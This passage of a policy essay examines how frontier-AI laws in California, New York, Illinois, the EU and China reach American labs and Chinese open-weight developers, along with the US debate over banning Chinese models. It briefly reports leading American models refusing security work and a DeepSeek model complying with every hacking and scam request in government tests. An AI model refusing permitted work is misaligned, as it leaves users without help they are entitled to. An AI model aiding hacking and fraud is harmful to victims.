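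The proposal answers part of the institute's complaint by suggesting what might trigger or end a pause. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In terms of the game above, the proposal gives rivals a way to agree but little reason to trust one another.

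The exchange of figures was a modest first step toward trust. Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's perplexity would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. Kaplan published Anthropic's within about two weeks and said this was "responding in kind". This is unusually direct evidence that one company's sacrifice led a rival to make the same one, although disclosing a number is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a model.

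Companies outside the agreement could still undo it. Suppose the leading American developers accepted a limit that cut their progress to 52% of its former speed, while open-weight developers four months behind continued at full speed. The gap would shrink by about half a month every month and disappear in a little over eight months. It might take longer, since followers learn from leaders, but a limit that Z.ai and Moonshot did not share would give the world much less extra time than intended.

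## Laws that bind the followers

A limit agreed among companies binds only those that join, but a law can also bind the rest. Laws in force in California and the European Union already make parts of the voluntary safety frameworks mandatory, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. These laws bind large American companies fairly well, but they have much less power over a Chinese company that publishes its weights.

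### From company practice to California law

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that it adopts key elements of a report by a state-appointed group of experts. The legislature wrote in its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of safety frameworks as a best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. Few of the earlier cases offer such direct evidence that voluntary caution shaped a law.

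The act covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Each must publish a short report with every new model, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A "large" frontier developer, whose revenue combined with its affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and regularly tell the state about risks from models it uses internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

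A company can meet the reporting duty with the system card, or technical description, that it would probably have published anyway, so careful companies could accept the law with little extra work. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters and two technology trade groups among its opponents. Anthropic may have supported the bill out of conviction, but it also stood to gain from a law that made rivals do work it was already doing.

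The biggest change under California's act is that a large developer must now by law follow its own framework. But the company still writes the framework, and it can weaken it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The act didn't stop Anthropic from making its promise to pause conditional in February 2026. It also doesn't require anyone to delay a dangerous model, vet its users or keep its weights closed.

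The act's definition of catastrophic risk addresses the excuse that a rival's model is just as dangerous. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes information that is already public in similar form, but only if people can get it from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. The exclusion therefore doesn't apply if the only other source is a competitor's chatbot.

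The same definition covers cyberattacks only if a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. If a ransomware gang used a model to write an exploit and then directed the attack itself, the attack would probably fall outside the definition, although such attacks were one of the main fears about Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3.

### New York borrows the text, Illinois adds audits

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendments replaced much of the original text with California's. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* quotes Hochul's statement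 that the result "builds on California's recently adopted framework". This is clear de jure spread, since New York adopted California's rule and named it as the source.

However, copying California made New York's law weaker than the version its legislature first passed. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the original act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. That clause could have caught some fast followers, but the final act uses California's definition of a covered model, which has no such clause. New York did keep its stricter 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

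Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers, every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes audits, starting in 2030, of how developers handled their own safety protocols, but California's enacted law left them out. Audits matter because a company can publish a good framework and then ignore it, and outsiders have few other ways of finding out.

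### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

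Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice the Commission published in July 2025. Under the code's safety chapter, they write a framework that defines levels of risk in advance, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by inspecting models, restricting their sale and imposing fines, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

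| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | The same | 10²⁵ for the strictest duties |
| Revenue threshold | $500 million for the strictest duties | The same | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
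| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU partially exempts open models. If a developer publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use under a free and open licence, it doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies. It still needs the copyright policy and the summary of training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a systemic risk, which include the most capable open models.

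Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model and have annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. The Commission's guidance doesn't accept licences with conditions like this as free and open, so Kimi K3 would probably not qualify for the exemption in any case.

### Four kinds of follower

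| Follower | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Large American rival | All duties | All duties, for models above the threshold |
| American start-up with revenue under $500 million | Basic duties if it trains a model above 10²⁶ operations, otherwise none | Basic duties if it offers the model in the EU, and the strictest ones above 10²⁵ |
| Chinese company selling hosted access | The same thresholds, enforceable through its local business | The same duties, plus a legal representative in the EU |
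| Chinese company publishing weights | The same thresholds on paper, with little to enforce them against | The open-model exemption, unless the model poses a systemic risk; again little to enforce against |

The laws work best on large American rivals, because their offices, customers and money are within regulators' reach. Even for these companies, the laws set a low minimum standard. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave xAI's framework a D in July 2026, six months after California's law took effect.

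The start-up can escape the American laws because it is small or because its model took little computing power to train. California's legislature wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in the state's law every year.

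A common rule of thumb shows how a capable follower could stay under the thresholds:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Many recent models use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token. Suppose a company trains a model with 40 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. That takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold and about a fourteenth of California's. California's law would not cover the model even if it were as good at hacking as GLM-5.3. The Commission can classify a model below the EU's threshold as a systemic risk, but only after noticing that it is dangerous.

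California counts the computing used for later training, including reinforcement learning, so a company that keeps improving the same base model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, can't restart the count with each version.

Being foreign does not exempt a Chinese company that sells hosted access. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that New York's act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. California's definition of a frontier developer mentions neither nationality nor location. Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, although a younger company such as Moonshot may fall below it. More importantly, a company with paying customers in New York or Paris has business to lose there.

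These laws also apply to companies that publish their models' weights. In California, "deploying" a model includes letting others copy or modify it, and EU law treats a free download as one way of placing a model on the market. But the laws are hard to enforce. A company with no office or sales in California can ignore a $1 million fine, and if the Commission ordered a model off the European market, the copies already downloaded would still work. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a comparison of policy in the EU, the United States, China and Britain, found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how a developer should release an advanced model openly.

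### Hosts, business users and government buyers

If a government has no authority over the developer, it can still impose duties on the companies that distribute or use the model. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) points out that people who want dangerous weights would usually download them from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. All of these companies are subject to American law. MacCarthy proposes safety tests for every model, open or closed, and a ban on those that fail.

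A ban on hosting the files could stop many of the casual misusers in Commey's model, but it would do much less against a state agency or a gang with its own hardware. One objection is that only law-abiding people would obey the ban, while criminals would download the files elsewhere. MacCarthy answers that people say the same about gun laws, which work anyway. The comparison is imperfect because people can copy a file, unlike a gun, a million times for free.

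The US Commerce Department may already have the power to impose such a ban. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes two precedents under a programme covering foreign information technology. In June 2024 the department prohibited the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, because Russian law could force it to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it prohibited a category of products, certain technology for internet-connected cars from suppliers under Chinese or Russian control. Under the first approach the department could target Moonshot or Z.ai by name, and under the second it could set rules for a type of model.

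A softer option is to make hosts responsible for the models they offer. In 2025 the Trump administration considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). At present, hosts often leave customers to check the models. Microsoft says in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, including the Chinese open-weight ones.

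Under the European Commission's current guidance, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution of a model and another company builds that model into a product sold there, the second company takes on the developer's duties. A European business therefore can't avoid the rules by choosing a model whose developer excludes the EU.

Government purchasing can also spread a standard well beyond the government. SP 800-171, a federal guideline on protecting sensitive information, started as voluntary advice and later became a condition in defence contracts. Tests for AI models could become a contract condition in the same way. Just Security estimates that $60 million a year would pay for CAISI to run them regularly, including on Chinese models.

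### Why Washington didn't ban open weights

The release of Kimi K3 prompted senior US officials to debate much harsher measures in the summer of 2026. They discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist for the makers of Chinese open models and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, according to New York Times reporting relayed in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American open models more competitive. Mozilla, which favours open models, wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

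Companies lobbied on both sides. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Anthropic cited national security in pushing for restrictions on Chinese rivals, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that the two companies would lock in their lead. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) quotes David Sacks, the outside White House adviser, accusing the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". Nvidia is no more neutral than Anthropic, because it sells chips to people who run open models.

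The best argument against a ban is that it would take useful models away from defenders while leaving the weights with attackers abroad. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, notes that American companies use Chinese models because they are cheap, run on a company's own machines and help with security work that the leading American models refuse. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that bans reduce the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and compares them to the heavy American tariffs on Chinese electric cars.

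Supporters of restrictions reply that the models are unsafe as well as cheap. In CAISI's tests, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes letting any model into the American market if it passes tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. Moonshot and OpenAI would face the same tests, which makes this rule fairer than a ban based on nationality and better at spreading a leader's precautions. It would still depend on hosts to keep out models that failed.

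The administration chose a policy that does the opposite. Under a voluntary framework that it did not plan to publish, companies submit closed models for government review before release, but nothing in the framework restricts open models once they are out. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that this could help Chinese open-source companies. Developers that keep control of their models also face more scrutiny than those that release them openly.

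*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese company on the Entity List, its export blacklist, over distillation. A listing might not achieve much. Z.ai was already on the list when it published GLM-5.3, and the list restricts what Americans may export to a company, not what they may download from it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after weights are public, but only at certain chokepoints. In June, by contrast, a single letter from the Commerce Department made Anthropic switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide.

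### The House chairmen's proposals

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open models. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that their 12 recommendations include barring these models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairmen also want a list of the AI components in each product, regular government testing and an American programme to build open models, but none of these recommendations is law yet.

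The chairmen worry mainly about dependence. In the report's foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. An AI model is harder to trace than a radio mast because a company can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

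The chairmen's argument also draws on Anthropic's caution. The foreword describes GLM-5.3 as comparable to Mythos Preview, a model "deemed too dangerous for general release just five months earlier". By withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic had given lawmakers a simple way to explain why a downloadable model of similar ability was alarming. This indirect effect of cautious release outlasted the head start, although the chairmen had started their investigation for other reasons and would probably have made similar recommendations without it.

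The proposals would put little direct financial pressure on Chinese developers. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. But neither company has a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer or has paid one, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). California could press carmakers because they stood to lose sales. If DoorDash stopped using a free model, the model's developer would lose influence and perhaps future customers, but no current revenue.

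A purchasing ban also does not stop attackers from using a model. The chairmen cite a series of breaches at large South Korean financial institutions in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Keeping DeepSeek out of American government contracts would not have protected those institutions.

### China's own rules

China regulates AI services more heavily than the United States does. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. These companies must prevent illegal output, including political content that the government forbids. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities.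 Under a 2024 technical standard, providers should build on registered models and check that the models refuse at least 95% of a set of questions they shouldn't answer.

These duties apply to the service, and the measures exclude research and products that companies don't offer to the mainland public. Someone in Ohio who runs GLM-5.3 on a private server is not offering a service in China, and no Chinese regulator can inspect the server. Z.ai can meet many of its duties with filters and monitoring on its own website, but neither comes with the weights.

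Political restrictions trained into a model's weights, however, remain when the model is used abroad. Just Security reports that Chinese models running entirely on American hardware still repeat the Chinese government's positions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, and that CAISI has found this tendency growing with each new model. Companies abroad may therefore be using models shaped partly by Chinese censorship law. This fits Siegmann and Anderljung's argument about timing. It is a kind of de facto spread, but it hardly raises standards, and users can try to remove the restrictions by retraining the model.

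Only the Chinese government can stop Z.ai or Moonshot before they publish. Uren reports that Beijing is apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models, and doubts that it will stay comfortable with companies releasing powerful hacking tools to everyone. Such restrictions would bind the followers that American and European laws struggle to reach. But if Beijing adopted them to protect commercial secrets, they might limit foreigners' access without making the models any safer.

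### Whether any of these laws has raised standards abroad

Within the United States, California's law has clearly influenced New York's. Evidence of influence across national borders is much weaker. Large American companies published fuller frameworks as the Californian and European deadlines approached. A framework published to comply with either law usually covers a model that people use everywhere, so people in other countries may get some benefit. But these companies had frameworks before the laws existed, and several weakened their promises to pause at about the time of the deadlines.

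Followers that the laws cannot easily reach have a worse record. Z.ai had still not published a framework by July 2026, and no Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories to its code of practice in 2025. Companies can also offer different terms in different markets. In 2025, Meta's licence for Llama 4 denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use its multimodal models. Whatever part European rules played in that decision, they did not give everyone the same product.

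Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 is the closest thing to a raised standard in China, but the company did not point to a foreign law when it publicly explained the delay.

Better evidence would be a change that a company had no legal duty to make. For example, Moonshot might publish risk assessments in the form the EU requires and apply the same safeguards to its Chinese customers. Researchers could also check whether Chinese developers with many European customers become more careful than those with few, much as Saikawa compared countries by where they exported cars. The comparison would be rough because there are so few developers. But if one delayed releasing its weights everywhere because a European test had gone badly, the delay would be hard to explain without the EU's rules.
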